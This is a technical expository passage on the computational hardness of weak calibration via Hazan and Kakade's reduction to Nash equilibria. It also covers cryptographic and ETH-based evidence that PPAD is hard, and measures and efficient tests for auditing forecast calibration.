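The same reasoning works for any game. Let R(p) be the distribution over pairs of actions that results when both players respond to the forecast p, so that p is a fixed point of R if R(p) = p. The proof (Lemmas 4 to 7 in the paper) shows that low calibration error forces the forecasts to lie near a fixed point, and that the responses to such forecasts form an approximate equilibrium. The distance between two distributions is the sum of the absolute differences in their probabilities.

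Lemma 4 bounds how much expected payoff is lost by smoothing. Shifting each of k probabilities by at most δ changes the expected payoff of any action by at most kδ. The shift can therefore raise one action's expected payoff by kδ and lower another's by the same amount, so the smoothed response earns at most 2kδ less than the best response to the original forecast.

By Lemma 5, when the forecast moves by some distance, a player's smoothed response moves by at most 2/δ² times that distance. If two forecasts are close together, the random shifts produce almost the same set of shifted forecasts from each, so the average responses are almost the same. The lemma requires more than two actions and a δ below 1/k. Matching pennies has only two actions per player, so it illustrates the mechanism, but the theorem does not cover it.

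Lemma 7 brings in calibration. Take the rounds in which the forecast gave some weight to a particular corner p. In those rounds:

- the average forecast is within ε of p, because each cell is less than ε across;
- the average outcome is close to the average forecast, because the forecaster is weakly calibrated;
- the expected outcome is close to R(p), because each forecast is within ε of p and, by Lemma 5, each player's response is within 2ε/δ² of the response to p.

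So the chosen corner p must be close to R(p). The expected distance between them is at most C + ε + 4ε/δ², where C is the weak calibration rate, the sum of the sizes of the average errors at all the corners.

Lemma 6 turns this closeness into an equilibrium. Suppose the distance between p and R(p) is at most γ. Each player's strategy in R(p) is within 2kδ of the best response to the forecast of the other player. The other player's actual strategy differs from that forecast by at most γ, which can lower the player's own payoff by γ and raise the payoff of a deviation by γ. So R(p) is a (2γ + 2kδ)-approximate equilibrium. (The lemma's title in the paper states the converse.)

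The width δ involves a trade-off. A larger δ makes the responses more stable, but it also makes them less profitable. Hazan and Kakade set δ = ε^(1/3), which makes ε/δ² equal to ε^(1/3) as well. Let F be the calibration rate that the forecaster guarantees on every sequence of T outcomes, when there are d = k² possible outcomes. A random quantity that is never negative exceeds twice its average at most half the time, so with probability at least 1/2 the distance γ is at most 2F + 10ε^(1/3). Lemma 6 then gives an equilibrium error of at most

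4F + 20ε^(1/3) + 2kε^(1/3) ≤ 4F + 22kε^(1/3).

The algorithm may fail in up to half of its runs, but a failure is easy to detect because checking an approximate equilibrium takes only about 2k² multiplications. A user can therefore rerun the algorithm until a result passes the check. The chance of twenty failures in a row is less than one in a million.

### How fine the forecasts must be

The bound is useful only for extremely fine forecasts. If each player has ten actions, there are 100 outcomes and the term 22kε^(1/3) is 220ε^(1/3), which falls to 0.1 only when ε is about 9 × 10⁻¹¹. At ε = 0.001, the term is 22. A bound that large gives no information, because payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and every pair of strategies is therefore a 1-approximate equilibrium.

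Part of this comes from rounding up at the end of the proof. If the proof keeps the terms 20ε^(1/3) and 2kε^(1/3) separate, the requirement on ε for ten actions is about 1.6 × 10⁻⁸.

Nobody would solve a ten-action game this way, because an exhaustive search is feasible at that size. The search, described by Chen and colleagues, guesses which actions each player uses with positive probability and solves a linear programme for each guess. Ten actions per player give about a million guesses, which an ordinary computer can work through, but a hundred actions give about 10^60. The theorem is about how the work grows with the number of actions, so the required 1/ε only has to be polynomial in k.

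Hazan and Kakade state as a corollary that PPAD ⊆ RP if a weak calibration algorithm meets two conditions. For some constant c > 0, it reaches a calibration rate of ε^c at every precision ε, and its total running time over all rounds is polynomial in d and 1/ε.

The corollary follows from the bound. To get an equilibrium error of at most η, it is enough to make each of the two terms at most η/2, which requires ε to be no larger than either (η/44k)³ or (η/8)^(1/c). Both limits allow 1/ε to be polynomial in k and 1/η, so the forecaster's total running time is too. The algorithm would then find equilibria fast, which is possible only if PPAD ⊆ RP.

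When η = 1/k and c is at least 1/3, the required precision is about 1/(85,000 d³), so Peng summarises the theorem as ruling out efficient deterministic forecasters with an error of 1/d³.

This is a looser kind of hardness than PPAD-completeness. Weak calibration is not itself a problem in PPAD, because a forecaster interacts with its surroundings over many rounds and doesn't return a single answer that can be checked. Also, a standard reduction translates one instance into one other instance, while this one runs the forecaster many times with random outcomes, so the conclusion is about randomised algorithms.

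### Which forecasters the theorem covers

The corollary applies only to forecasters that guarantee calibration on every sequence of outcomes. The simulated players choose their actions in response to each forecast, so the forecaster in the reduction faces an adversary. The argument would not work for outcomes drawn from a fixed distribution, where calibration is easy.

The hardness result also requires the number of outcomes, k, to grow. For any fixed k, the exhaustive search over sets of actions already finds an equilibrium in polynomial time, so a forecaster that did the same would not be surprising. The result therefore does not establish hardness for yes-or-no events or any other fixed number of outcomes. For yes-or-no events, *Efficient Sequential Calibration with $O(T^{2/3-\epsilon})$ Error Bound* (2026) gives an efficient algorithm whose total error over T rounds grows slightly more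 slowly than the T^(2/3) of Foster and Vohra's method.

The forecaster must also be deterministic. Peng writes that the result "crucially depends on determinism". The simulated players respond to the stated forecast. A randomised forecaster would have to hide its draw from them, so they could respond only to the distribution of possible forecasts, and the argument that p is close to R(p) would fail.

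Randomising also makes the forecaster's calculation easier. In the matching-pennies cycle, none of the four forecasts equals the outcome it causes. But if the forecaster picks one of the four at random, the average forecast and the average outcome are both 25% for each pair. A computer can quickly find such a balanced mixture for any map from a region to itself. It starts at any point, applies the map T times, and picks at random one of the T points to which it applied the map. The average movement is the distance from the first point to the last divided by T, which is tiny when T is large.

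*Phi-Regret and Multicalibration*, a 2026 tutorial chapter, describes a related condition that has to hold only on average over the forecaster's random draw. It explains that a randomised forecaster can meet its calibration targets by satisfying this condition in each round and using a standard learning algorithm to decide which errors to correct. Efficient algorithms for the condition exist under mild assumptions. Conversely, an efficient forecaster of this kind can be used to solve the condition. A randomised forecaster therefore does not have to search for a fixed point, although it may still need a great many rounds.

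### A limit that doesn't depend on PPAD

Hazan and Kakade left two questions open: whether strong calibration has an efficient algorithm, and how many rounds either kind of calibration takes. Later lower bounds by Peng and by Fishelson and colleagues answer much of this for strong calibration. A short extra step extends these bounds to weak calibration.

Both lower bounds apply to a forecaster that spreads each forecast over several grid points, with a weight on each. Each forecast from a weakly calibrated forecaster can be written this way because it is a weighted average of the corners of a grid cell. Replacing the forecast with those corners moves it by at most ε. A forecaster with a weak calibration rate of F would therefore have an error of at most F + ε by the measure used in the lower bounds.

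The corollary allows ε = 1/d and F = ε^c. With these values, both bounds imply that the number of rounds grows faster than any polynomial in d, and each round takes at least one step of computation. So no algorithm satisfies the corollary's conditions, whether or not PPAD is hard.

The reduction remains valid and is still informative about coarser calibration. Suppose F stays at 0.01 while ε shrinks like 1/k⁴. The bound 4F + 22kε^(1/3) then approaches 0.04 as k grows. At a constant error, the lower bounds allow the number of rounds to be polynomial in d, so they don't rule out a fast deterministic forecaster, and any obstacle would have to come from the computation within the rounds. But such a forecaster would find equilibria with an error close to 0.04 in polynomial time, which would improve on the k^O(log k/η²) algorithm.

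Both the reduction and the lower bounds concern producing forecasts. The reduction never calculates the calibration error of the transcript it generates. It relies on the forecaster's guarantee that the error will be low, and one only has to check the equilibrium at the end.

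## How good is the evidence that PPAD is hard?

Hazan and Kakade's reduction rules out a fast forecaster only if randomised algorithms cannot solve every PPAD problem in polynomial time, which nobody has proved. The evidence for this assumption comes from failed attempts to find fast algorithms, from lower bounds in restricted models of computation and, above all, from cryptography.

### Why P ≠ NP would not settle the matter

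If P = NP, then PPAD is easy, because a computer could quickly find any solution that it can quickly check. A proof that PPAD is hard would therefore prove P ≠ NP. But as far as anyone knows, every PPAD problem could have a fast algorithm even if P ≠ NP.

Reducing 3-SAT to End of the Line would be the natural way to close this gap, since it would make PPAD problems NP-hard, but Garg, Pandey and Srinivasan (2015) recall that no such reduction exists unless NP = coNP. The reduction would turn each formula into an End of the Line instance, and any solution of that instance back into either a satisfying assignment or the answer "unsatisfiable". Every instance has a solution, so for an unsatisfiable formula that solution would be a short proof of unsatisfiability. Anyone could verify it by repeating the translation, checking the solution with a few circuit evaluations and reading off the answer.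 Most complexity theorists doubt that every unsatisfiable formula has such a short proof.

### Hard instances from cryptography

Since NP-hardness is out of reach, researchers have tried to show that a fast algorithm for PPAD would break cryptography. *No Polynomial-Time Algorithm For Tarski Fixed Points Unless Cryptographic Assumptions Fail* (Batziou, Hollender and colleagues, 2026) surveys these results. Most start from a long computation that nobody knows how to shortcut. It begins in state 0 and applies the same rule repeatedly until it reaches a final state. Each state comes with a short proof of its position in the sequence. The states form a line, and finding its end means finding the result of the computation.

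End of the Line also needs a predecessor circuit, and many computations are hard to run backwards. Bitansky, Paneth and Rosen dealt with this in 2015 with a technique called reversible pebbling. Each point on the new line stores several states. A move adds or removes state i and is allowed only when state i − 1 is also stored (state 0 is always available), so every move can be undone. With room for two states, four moves reach state 3: add state 1, add state 2, remove state 1, add state 3. With room for three, 13 moves reach state 7. In general, room for j states is enough to reach state 2^j − 1 in (3^j − 1)/2 moves, so a computation with about 2^100 steps needs room for only 100 states.

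Without the short proofs, a solver could write down an arbitrary state and look for a nearby place where its line breaks off. The proofs prevent this because a point that contains an unproven state has no arrows and so doesn't count as a solution. A fast algorithm for End of the Line would therefore have to find a shortcut through the computation or forge a proof.

The constructions differ in what they assume:

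| Year | Assumptions that together make PPAD hard |
|---|---|
| 2015 | Indistinguishability obfuscation secure against quasi-polynomial attacks, and sub-exponentially hard injective one-way functions |
| 2015 | Polynomially secure obfuscation and one-way permutations |
| 2021 | Sub-exponentially hard learning with errors (LWE) |
| 2022 | Polynomially hard LWE and iterated squaring |
| 2025 | Polynomially hard LWE and an average-case assumption about computations with limited memory |
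| 2026 | Short integer solution (SIS) and an exponentially hard planted search problem |

"Polynomially hard" means that no polynomial-time attack works. "Sub-exponentially hard" is a stronger assumption, because it also excludes attacks that take up to 2^(s^c) steps for some constant c > 0, where s is the size of the problem.

Indistinguishability obfuscation scrambles a program without changing what it does, so that nobody can tell which of two equivalent programs of the same size it came from. A one-way function is easy to compute and hard to invert. Garg and colleagues replaced the original assumptions with weaker, polynomial ones, but obfuscation was still much more elaborate than the tools most cryptography uses.

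LWE is the problem of finding a secret list of numbers from many linear equations about them modulo some number q, each with a small random error. Without the errors, the secret could be found with school algebra. Iterated squaring is the problem of squaring a number T times modulo a product of two secret primes. Anyone who knows the primes has a shortcut, but everyone else seems to need all T steps. Bitansky, Choudhuri and colleagues (2022) combined the assumptions that these two problems are hard. *Unambiguous SNARGs for P from LWE with Applications to PPAD Hardness* (Chen, Freitag and colleagues, 2025) replaced the assumption about iterated squaring with the assumption about memory.

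The SIS problem is to find, given a random matrix A, a nonzero list z of small integers with Az = 0 modulo q. According to *Beyond LWE* (2026), Miklós Ajtai showed in 1996 that solving random instances of SIS is at least as hard as approximating certain lattice problems in the worst case. The design of ML-DSA, a digital signature standard, also comes from this line of work. Arka Rai Choudhuri's 2026 result assumes that SIS stays hard even when the entries of z may be quasi-polynomially large. This is a stronger assumption than the usual one, because allowing larger entries makes a solution easier to find. The result also assumes a way to generate puzzles whose hidden ℓ-bit solutions take time exponential in ℓ to recover.

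A polynomial-time algorithm for PPAD would refute at least one assumption in every row of the table, though not necessarily all of them. For example, SIS could still be hard if the planted search problem turned out to be easy. But the rows draw on several areas of cryptography, and researchers have attacked some of these problems for decades without finding a fast algorithm.

This evidence also fits what Hazan and Kakade need. Their conclusion is about randomised algorithms, and the cryptographic lower bounds that Batziou and colleagues derive hold for those too. A computer can also generate hard instances from the constructions, so the difficulty isn't confined to a few contrived inputs that nobody could find.

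Almost all these results apply to a smaller class, UEOPL, whose problems have a single line with a counter that increases along it. A fast algorithm for UEOPL would therefore remove most of the cryptographic evidence without necessarily making the rest of PPAD easy.

### Fine and constant precision

Finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete when the permitted error η shrinks like a fixed power of 1/k, so all the evidence that PPAD is hard applies to this problem. When η is constant, such as 0.01 for games of every size, Lipton, Markakis and Mehta's algorithm takes only k^O(log k) steps, which is quasi-polynomial. If the constant-error problem were PPAD-complete, every problem in PPAD would have a quasi-polynomial algorithm.

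Rubinstein (2016) proved in *Settling the complexity of computing approximate two-player Nash equilibria* that this algorithm is close to the best possible, assuming the exponential time hypothesis (ETH) for PPAD. The hypothesis is that solving End of the Line instances takes 2^Ω̃(N) steps, where N is the total size of an instance's two circuits. The tilde allows for powers of log N, so this means at least about 2^(N/(log N)^c) steps for some constant c.

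Rubinstein turns an End of the Line instance of size N into a game with roughly k = 2^√N actions per player. If N is 10,000, k is about 2^100, so an algorithm that takes 2^10,000 steps on the original instance takes about k^100, or k^(log₂ k), steps. Solving the game much faster than k^(log k) would therefore solve End of the Line faster than the hypothesis allows.

The theorem proves this for some constant η but doesn't show that any particular value, such as 0.04, is small enough. It cannot hold for every η below 1 in two-player games, because a polynomial-time algorithm reaches an error of about 0.31. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) cite this algorithm in *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* and extend the hardness result to every constant error below 1, but only for games with more players.

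*The Fine-Grained Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibrium and Free Games* (Golowich, 2026) covers much of the range between constant and fine precision. When η shrinks more slowly than 1/√k, the algorithm of Lipton and colleagues, which takes k^O(log k/η²) steps, is again close to optimal. The proof assumes ETH for PPAD and a second conjecture, "PCP for PPAD". *Exploring the Tractability Frontier of Hylland-Zeckhauser Models* (2026) explains that the second conjecture concerns whether a circuit problem remains PPAD-hard even if a solution may violate a fixed fraction of the gates. OpenAI has announced a proof of this conjecture, though the Hylland-Zeckhauser paper still treats it as a hypothesis. If the proof holds, Golowich's bound would depend only on ETH for PPAD.

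### What the refutation of ETH changes

The original exponential time hypothesis was about 3-SAT. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) reports that the algorithms that refuted the hypothesis in October 2026 take 2^O(v log log v/√log v) steps on a formula with v variables. *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (Dias and Lima, 2026) reports that the bound improves to 2^O(v/√log v) if the number of clauses is at most a fixed multiple of v.

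These algorithms also apply to End of the Line, because a computer can translate an instance into 3-SAT:

1. Build a circuit that takes a label x, runs S and then P, and tests whether the result differs from x. If it does, no arrow leaves x. An instance of size N has at most N label bits and O(N) gates, as *On the Limits of Anonymity in Equilibrium Computation* (2026) notes, so the new circuit also has O(N) gates.
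2. Introduce a variable for each bit of x and for the output of each gate. A few short clauses per gate force its output to be correct. For a gate that computes "a or b", three clauses are enough.
3. Add a clause requiring the test to succeed. Any satisfying assignment then contains a solution x. A second formula of the same kind covers the points where a line starts, excluding the all-zeros point.
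4. Run the new algorithm to find out which formula is satisfiable, then fix the bits of x one at a time, running it again after each choice.

The formulas have O(N) variables and O(N) clauses, so the procedure takes 2^O(N/√log N) steps. This refutes any version of ETH for PPAD that requires 2^(cN) steps for some constant c > 0. It does not refute Rubinstein's version, because the tilde in that bound allows the exponent to be smaller by a power of log N. If log₂ N is 64, the new algorithms divide the exponent by about 8, ignoring constants. If the hypothesis allows a factor of (log N)², it would still hold if an algorithm divided the exponent by 4,096. Deng and colleagues also conclude that the new algorithms do not directly contradict the hypothesis.

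Rubinstein's lower bound on Nash equilibria is unchanged too, since it is stated as k^(log^(1−o(1)) k) and the o(1) absorbs such factors. Even if a much faster algorithm solved End of the Line in 2^(N^0.75) steps, the same reduction would still give a weaker but superpolynomial lower bound of about k^√(log k). The bound would stop being superpolynomial only if the running time fell to about 2^√N.

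The translation also helps little when the circuits are much larger than the labels. With labels of 100 bits and circuits of 10,000 gates, trying every label takes 2^100 steps, whereas the formula has more than 10,000 variables. Batziou and colleagues make a similar point about UEOPL. They measure its difficulty by the number of bits in the counter, which can be far smaller than the size of the circuits, and conclude that the refutation doesn't directly falsify even the strict exponential hypothesis for that problem. Given the recent progress, they still assume a weaker hypothesis.

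None of this yields a practical method for solving games. Dias and Lima worked out the constants in OpenAI's proof for formulas with a bounded number of clauses per variable. The proof guarantees an improvement over trying all assignments only when the total number of variables and clauses is so large that writing it takes more than a billion binary digits.

### How plausible is the surviving hypothesis?

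ETH for PPAD has lost some of its support. In 2016, Rubinstein gave two reasons to think a refutation was unlikely. The first was that an algorithm that can only feed labels into the circuits and read the outputs needs exponentially many evaluations. The second was the wide use of the original ETH, which is now known to be false. The first argument still holds for algorithms restricted in that way, but it doesn't rule out faster algorithms of other kinds. A 3-SAT solver that can only test assignments may also need 2^v tests, and the new algorithms avoid this by working with the formula's clauses directly. An algorithm for End of the Line could similarly exploit the structure of the circuits.

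A natural replacement for ETH is the assumption that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2^(v^(1−c)) steps for any constant c > 0. Brunner and colleagues show that this "weak ETH" is equivalent to a hypothesis from 1990, and they consider it plausible. But *Inapproximability of Euclidean Steiner Tree* (2026) says that whether it is reasonable is open to debate among theorists.

ETH for PPAD is at least as strong an assumption as weak ETH. By the translation above, an algorithm that solved 3-SAT in 2^(v^0.99) steps would solve End of the Line in about 2^(N^0.99) steps, which would refute ETH for PPAD. An equally fast algorithm for End of the Line would not necessarily help with 3-SAT. As of early December 2026, no published algorithm appears to refute either hypothesis.

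The refutation also narrows one of the cryptographic assumptions. Choudhuri's construction requires a planted search problem that takes time exponential in the length ℓ of the hidden solution. If a circuit with O(ℓ) gates can check a proposed solution, the same translation finds one in 2^O(ℓ/√log ℓ) steps, which is faster than the assumption allows. The assumption can therefore hold only for problems whose solutions take a larger circuit to check. The constructions based on LWE do not use this assumption.

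### Which hypothesis calibration depends on

Hazan and Kakade's theorem relies on the hardness of finding equilibria to fine precision, not on ETH for 3-SAT or for PPAD. The October algorithms are far from finding such equilibria in polynomial time. Lance Fortnow notes in Computational Complexity that these algorithms give nothing new even for familiar NP problems such as Subset Sum, because translating those problems into 3-SAT creates too many variables.

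ETH for PPAD matters only for coarser forecasters, whose calibration error F stays constant as the number of outcomes grows. The reduction turns such a forecaster into a method for finding equilibria with an error of about 4F, so Rubinstein's theorem applies only if 4F is below the theorem's unspecified constant. Because the reduction also uses random draws, ETH for PPAD would have to hold for randomised algorithms too.

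## Is calibration hard to check because it is hard to produce?

A fast checker exists for the error measure in Hazan and Kakade's theorem, even though the theorem rules out a fast forecaster unless PPAD is easy. The theorem would also make calibration hard to check if a fast checker could be used to build a fast forecaster, but that is impossible for this error measure unless PPAD is easy.

### One transcript or every sequence

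A forecaster needs one procedure whose error stays low for every sequence of outcomes, including those an adversary chooses in response to the forecasts. An auditor only has to calculate a number from one list of forecasts and one list of outcomes, both already fixed. The same difference makes a proposed Nash equilibrium quick to check and apparently slow to find.

Kakade and Foster's forecaster also does the auditor's work, since it keeps a running error for each corner of its grid. This takes little computation. Finding a forecast at which the past errors balance takes much more, but an auditor never has to do that.

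A different check is hard, but for a reason unrelated to PPAD. In this check, the auditor receives the forecaster's program and must certify that it will be weakly calibrated on every sequence of T yes-or-no outcomes. Given a 3-SAT formula with v variables and a fast, weakly calibrated forecaster, we can change the forecaster's program so that it reads the first v outcomes as an assignment of true and false to the variables. If the assignment satisfies the formula, the program states 0% in every later round. Otherwise it carries on as before.

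If T is much larger than v, the changed program has a large error on some sequence exactly when the formula has a satisfying assignment. Certifying that the program never has a large error is therefore coNP-hard, because it requires showing that no assignment satisfies the formula. A designer can still prove a guarantee for a particular program, as Kakade and Foster did for theirs, but no fast method can decide whether such a guarantee holds for every program unless P = NP.

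### Scoring a finished transcript

The weak calibration rate in the theorem is

(1/T) × the sum over all corners p of ‖ the sum over rounds of w_p(forecast) × (outcome − forecast) ‖.

Here the forecast is a list of d probabilities, and the outcome is a list with a 1 for what happened and 0s elsewhere. The weight w_p is how much of the forecast belongs to corner p, and the double bars mean the sum of the absolute values of the d entries.

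The sum runs over an exponentially large grid, but almost all of its terms are zero. A forecast lies in one cell, and a cell has only d corners. Take three outcomes, a grid of tenths, and a forecast of 42% sun, 35% rain and 23% snow. With a standard way of dividing the grid into cells, the auditor can find the corners by sorting:

1. In tenths, the running totals of the first two probabilities are 4.2 and 7.7. Rounding both down gives 4 and 7, which is the corner 40% sun, 30% rain, 30% snow.
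2. The total with the larger fractional part goes up by one first, then the other. This gives 4 and 8, then 5 and 8, which are the corners (40%, 40%, 20%) and (50%, 30%, 20%).
3. The weights are the differences between the sorted fractional parts: 1 − 0.7 = 0.3, 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5, and 0.2. The weighted average of the three corners is the original forecast.

If the day turns out sunny, the error is (0.58, −0.35, −0.23). The auditor adds 0.3 times this error to the first corner's total, 0.5 times to the second's and 0.2 times to the third's. After the last round, the auditor adds up the absolute values of all the totals and divides by T.

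Each round takes about d² multiplications, because there are d corners and the error has d entries. A whole transcript of T rounds takes about Td², plus the time to sort d numbers in each round. With 100 outcomes and a grid spacing of 0.001, the grid has more than 10^140 points. A transcript of 10,000 forecasts uses at most a million of them, and scoring it takes about 100 million multiplications, which a laptop can do in seconds. Checking strong calibration takes even less computation, because each forecast belongs to a single cell.

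Hazan and Kakade don't specify how to divide the grid, and an awkward division could make the cells harder to locate. But their reduction also has to find a forecast's corners and weights before it can return an equilibrium, so a grid that made this step slow would slow the reduction too.

Statement 2 of the argument, that checking forecasts is intractable, is therefore false for finished transcripts, even with many outcomes and the theorem's measure of error. The score measures only the forecasts the auditor has. To judge their source, the auditor needs enough data as well as enough computing time.

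### A large error that a one-point shift removes

An audit of a fixed model usually concerns such a source. For yes-or-no predictions, the first difficulty is choosing a measure of error that the auditor can estimate from a sample.

Suppose a model judges a large collection of claims, half of them true. It gives every false claim a 51% chance of being true and every true claim a 49% chance. None of the claims at 51% are true and all the claims at 49% are, so the forecast in each group is 51 points away from the actual share of true claims, and the expected calibration error is 0.51. Moving every forecast one point, to 50%, would make the model perfectly calibrated.

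*A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2022) uses the mirror image of this example, with the true cases slightly above 50%, to show that the ECE can jump when the predictions barely change. Binning doesn't reliably fix this. For the original example, the binned ECE is 0.51 with ten equal bins, because 49% and 51% fall on different sides of a boundary, but zero with eleven, because both fall in the middle bin.

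An auditor also cannot, in general, estimate the ECE from a finite sample. Błasiok and colleagues therefore start from a different quantity, the distance from calibration:

the smallest value of E|f(x) − g(x)| over all perfectly calibrated predictors g.

Here f(x) is the model's forecast for case x. In the example, the distance is 0.01.

The model from the first section, which stated 60%, 80% or 95% on 200 questions, has an ECE of 0.10. If we treat those 200 answers as the whole population, its distance from calibration is 0.05. A calibrated predictor's forecasts must add up to the number of right answers, but this model's forecasts add up to 165 and only 155 answers are right. Making it calibrated therefore requires changing its forecasts by a total of at least 10, or an average of at least 0.05 per answer.

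A change of exactly this size is enough. Nine of the wrong answers at 95% move to the 60% group, which then has 35 right out of 59. All 59 get a forecast of 59.3%. The other 91 answers from the 95% group, of which 80 are right, get 87.9%. Every forecast goes down, so the changes add up to exactly 10.

An engineer could not make this change without knowing which answers were wrong. The distance from calibration measures how far away the closest calibrated predictor is, and that predictor may be nearer than any repair an engineer can find. An engineer can replace each stated probability with its observed frequency without knowing which answers were wrong. The average size of this repair is the ECE, so the ECE is never smaller than the distance. Błasiok and colleagues prove that the distance is also at most the binned ECE plus the width of the widest bin. For example, a binned ECE of 0.03 with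 ten equal bins guarantees a distance of at most 0.13.

The adversary who brings rain exactly when the forecast is below 50% produces the same pattern against a forecaster that stays near 50%. That adversary can force a large ECE on any deterministic forecaster, but not a large distance from calibration. *Computational and Statistical Hardness of Calibration Distance* (Qiao, 2026) describes an efficient deterministic method by Arunachaleswaran, Collina, Roth and Shi whose average distance after T rounds shrinks like 2/√T on every yes-or-no sequence, which is about 0.02 after 10,000 rounds. By this measure, nearly calibrated yes-or-no forecasts are easy to produce as well as to check.

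### What the auditor can learn from forecasts and outcomes

Auditors usually record only each forecast and its outcome, and these pairs don't determine the distance from calibration. For example, in each of two populations, a model could say 49% half the time and 51% half the time, with half the cases at each forecast being true.

The first population has only four cases, one true and one false in each group. The best change is to move all four forecasts to 50%, so the distance is 0.01.

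The second population has 200 cases, 100 forecast at 49% and 100 at 51%, with 50 true and 50 false in each group. If we move one true case from 49% to 51% and one false case from 51% to 49%, then 49 of the 100 cases at 49% are true and 51 of the 100 at 51% are true, so the predictor is perfectly calibrated. Only two forecasts change, each by 0.02, so the average change across all 200 cases is 0.0002. An auditor who draws pairs at random sees the same frequencies from both populations.

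Błasiok and colleagues deal with this by defining a lower and an upper distance, which depend only on the pairs:

- The lower distance allows the calibrated predictor to split a case, for example by sending 2% of it to one forecast and leaving 98% at another. Formally, it is the smallest E|u − v| over all joint distributions of (u, v, y) in which (v, y) matches the model's forecasts and outcomes and u is perfectly calibrated for y.
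- The upper distance allows only a recoding of the stated numbers, so all cases with the same forecast must move together.

The true distance always lies between the lower and upper distances. In both populations, the lower is at most 0.0002 and the upper is 0.01. The true distance is at the top of this range in the small population and near the bottom in the large one.

The upper distance is at most four times the square root of the lower distance, so a lower distance of 0.0001 guarantees a true distance of at most 0.04. Błasiok and colleagues show that no measure based only on prediction-outcome pairs can avoid a quadratic gap. More computing power would not help an auditor avoid it, because the pairs don't contain the necessary information.

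The gap is much smaller for a finished transcript, because each case appears once and has a known outcome. Wang and Yang (2026) prove in *Sharp Integrality Gaps in Calibration Distance* that the average true distance of a yes-or-no transcript exceeds its lower distance by at most 41/T^(2/3). This limit is 0.41 for 1,000 cases, which is too loose to be very informative, but it falls to 0.004 for a million. They also prove a limit of m/T when the forecaster uses only m different numbers. A model that always rounds to a multiple of 10% uses at most 11, so on 1,000 questions the two distances differ by at most 0.011. Qiao can compute the exact distance of such a transcript in about T⁴ steps, although the exact distance is NP-hard to compute for general distributions.

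### The smooth calibration error

The lower distance has a close substitute that is easier to compute. The smooth calibration error is

the largest value of E[w(v) × (y − v)],

where v is the forecast, y is the outcome, and w is any weight function with values between −1 and 1 that changes no faster than its input. This is Kakade and Foster's weak calibration turned into a single number. If w could jump, the largest value would be the ECE.

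In the 49/51 example, the weights at 49% and 51% can differ by at most 0.02. One group contributes 0.255 to the average error and the other contributes −0.255, so the smooth calibration error is 0.255 × 0.02 = 0.0051. Weights of 1 and −1 would give 0.51.

| | 49/51 model | 60/80/95 model |
|---|---|---|
| Expected calibration error | 0.51 | 0.10 |
| Distance from calibration | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Smooth calibration error | 0.0051 | 0.059 |

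The ECE ranks the 49/51 model as much worse, and the other two measures rank it as better. Błasiok and colleagues prove that the smooth calibration error is always between half the lower distance and twice the lower distance. (In this table, the lower distance happens to equal the true distance for both models.)

The ECE may still be right about the 49/51 model, despite the table. Someone who acts whenever the forecast is at least 50% would act on every false claim and on no true one. The distance doesn't reflect this because it depends on how close the forecasts are, and 49% and 51% are close even though they fall on opposite sides of the cutoff.

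### A test in nearly linear time

The tester by Hu and colleagues computes the smooth calibration error of a sample and compares it with a threshold to distinguish perfect calibration from a lower distance to calibration of at least ε.

A weight function matters only at the n forecasts in the sample, so the auditor can replace it with n unknown weights x₁, …, xₙ. The auditor then solves a linear programme to find the weights between −1 and 1 that maximise the average of xᵢ × (yᵢ − vᵢ), where any two weights may differ by no more than their forecasts do. If the auditor sorts the forecasts, only neighbouring weights need this constraint, because the limits on neighbouring weights add up to the limits on distant ones. For 10,000 cases, that means 9,999 constraints instead of about 50 million, one for every pair.

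Every linear programme has a dual, which here is a minimisation problem with the same optimal value. This dual is a minimum-cost flow, a kind of shipping problem. Each case sits on a line at its stated probability, v. If the event happened, the case has a surplus of 1 − v, and if it didn't, the case has a deficit of v. Shipments must cancel all surpluses and deficits. Shipping one unit along the line costs the distance travelled, and shipping one to or from a central hub costs 1. The smallest total cost, divided by the number of cases n, is the smooth calibration error.

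For the 60/80/95 model, surpluses and deficits at the same forecast cancel without adding to the total. This leaves a surplus of 5 at 60%, nothing at 80% and a deficit of 15 at 95%. Moving the surplus from 60% to 95% adds 5 × 0.35 = 1.75. The remaining deficit of 10 has to be filled from the hub, which adds 10. Dividing the total of 11.75 by 200 gives the 0.059 in the table.

Hu and colleagues solve the shipping problem with dynamic programming, which builds the answer one case at a time. Working from left to right, the algorithm keeps a function that gives the lowest cost so far for each amount that might cross to the next case. The graph of this function consists of straight pieces, and each new case changes it in a simple way:

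1. The surplus or deficit of the case shifts the graph sideways.
2. The option of using the hub keeps every slope between −1 and 1.
3. The cost of crossing to the next case adds one new corner and changes the slopes on either side of it.

A tree-shaped data structure can change a whole range of slopes at once, so the calculation takes about log² n steps per case and O(n log² n) in total. For 10,000 cases, n log² n is about 1.8 million. A general-purpose solver would need at least n² steps, or 100 million, even under the most optimistic assumption about how fast computers can multiply matrices.

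The tester returns "yes" if the sample's smooth calibration error is at most ε/4. With enough cases, this error is within ε/4 of the source's, with probability at least 2/3. A calibrated source has an error of zero, so it passes. A source at a lower distance of ε has a smooth calibration error of at least ε/2, so its sample's error is at least ε/4. The proof leaves enough margin to settle ties at exactly ε/4.

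Telling a calibrated model from one at distance ε from calibration takes a number of cases proportional to 1/ε², and no tester can improve on this by more than a constant factor. Suppose a model always gives an event a probability of 50% + ε. The model is calibrated if the event happens with that probability, and at distance ε if it happens with probability 50%. Telling these two possibilities apart is the same as telling a slightly biased coin from a fair one, which takes about 1/ε² tosses.

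### A test in linear time

Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025), in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*, found a simpler test that takes O(n) steps. Their averaged two-bin calibration error (ATB) picks a random cutoff between 0 and 1. It adds up the errors (outcome minus forecast) for forecasts below the cutoff and squares the total, then does the same for forecasts above it. The ATB is the sum of the two squares, averaged over all cutoffs and divided by n².

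For the 60/80/95 model, the calculation fits in three lines:

| Cutoff | Total error below | Total error above | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% to 60% | 0 | −10 | 100 |
| 60% to 95% | +5 | −15 | 250 |
| 95% to 100% | −10 | 0 | 100 |

Weighting each line by the length of its interval gives 0.60 × 100 + 0.35 × 250 + 0.05 × 100 = 152.5. Dividing by 200² gives an ATB of about 0.0038.

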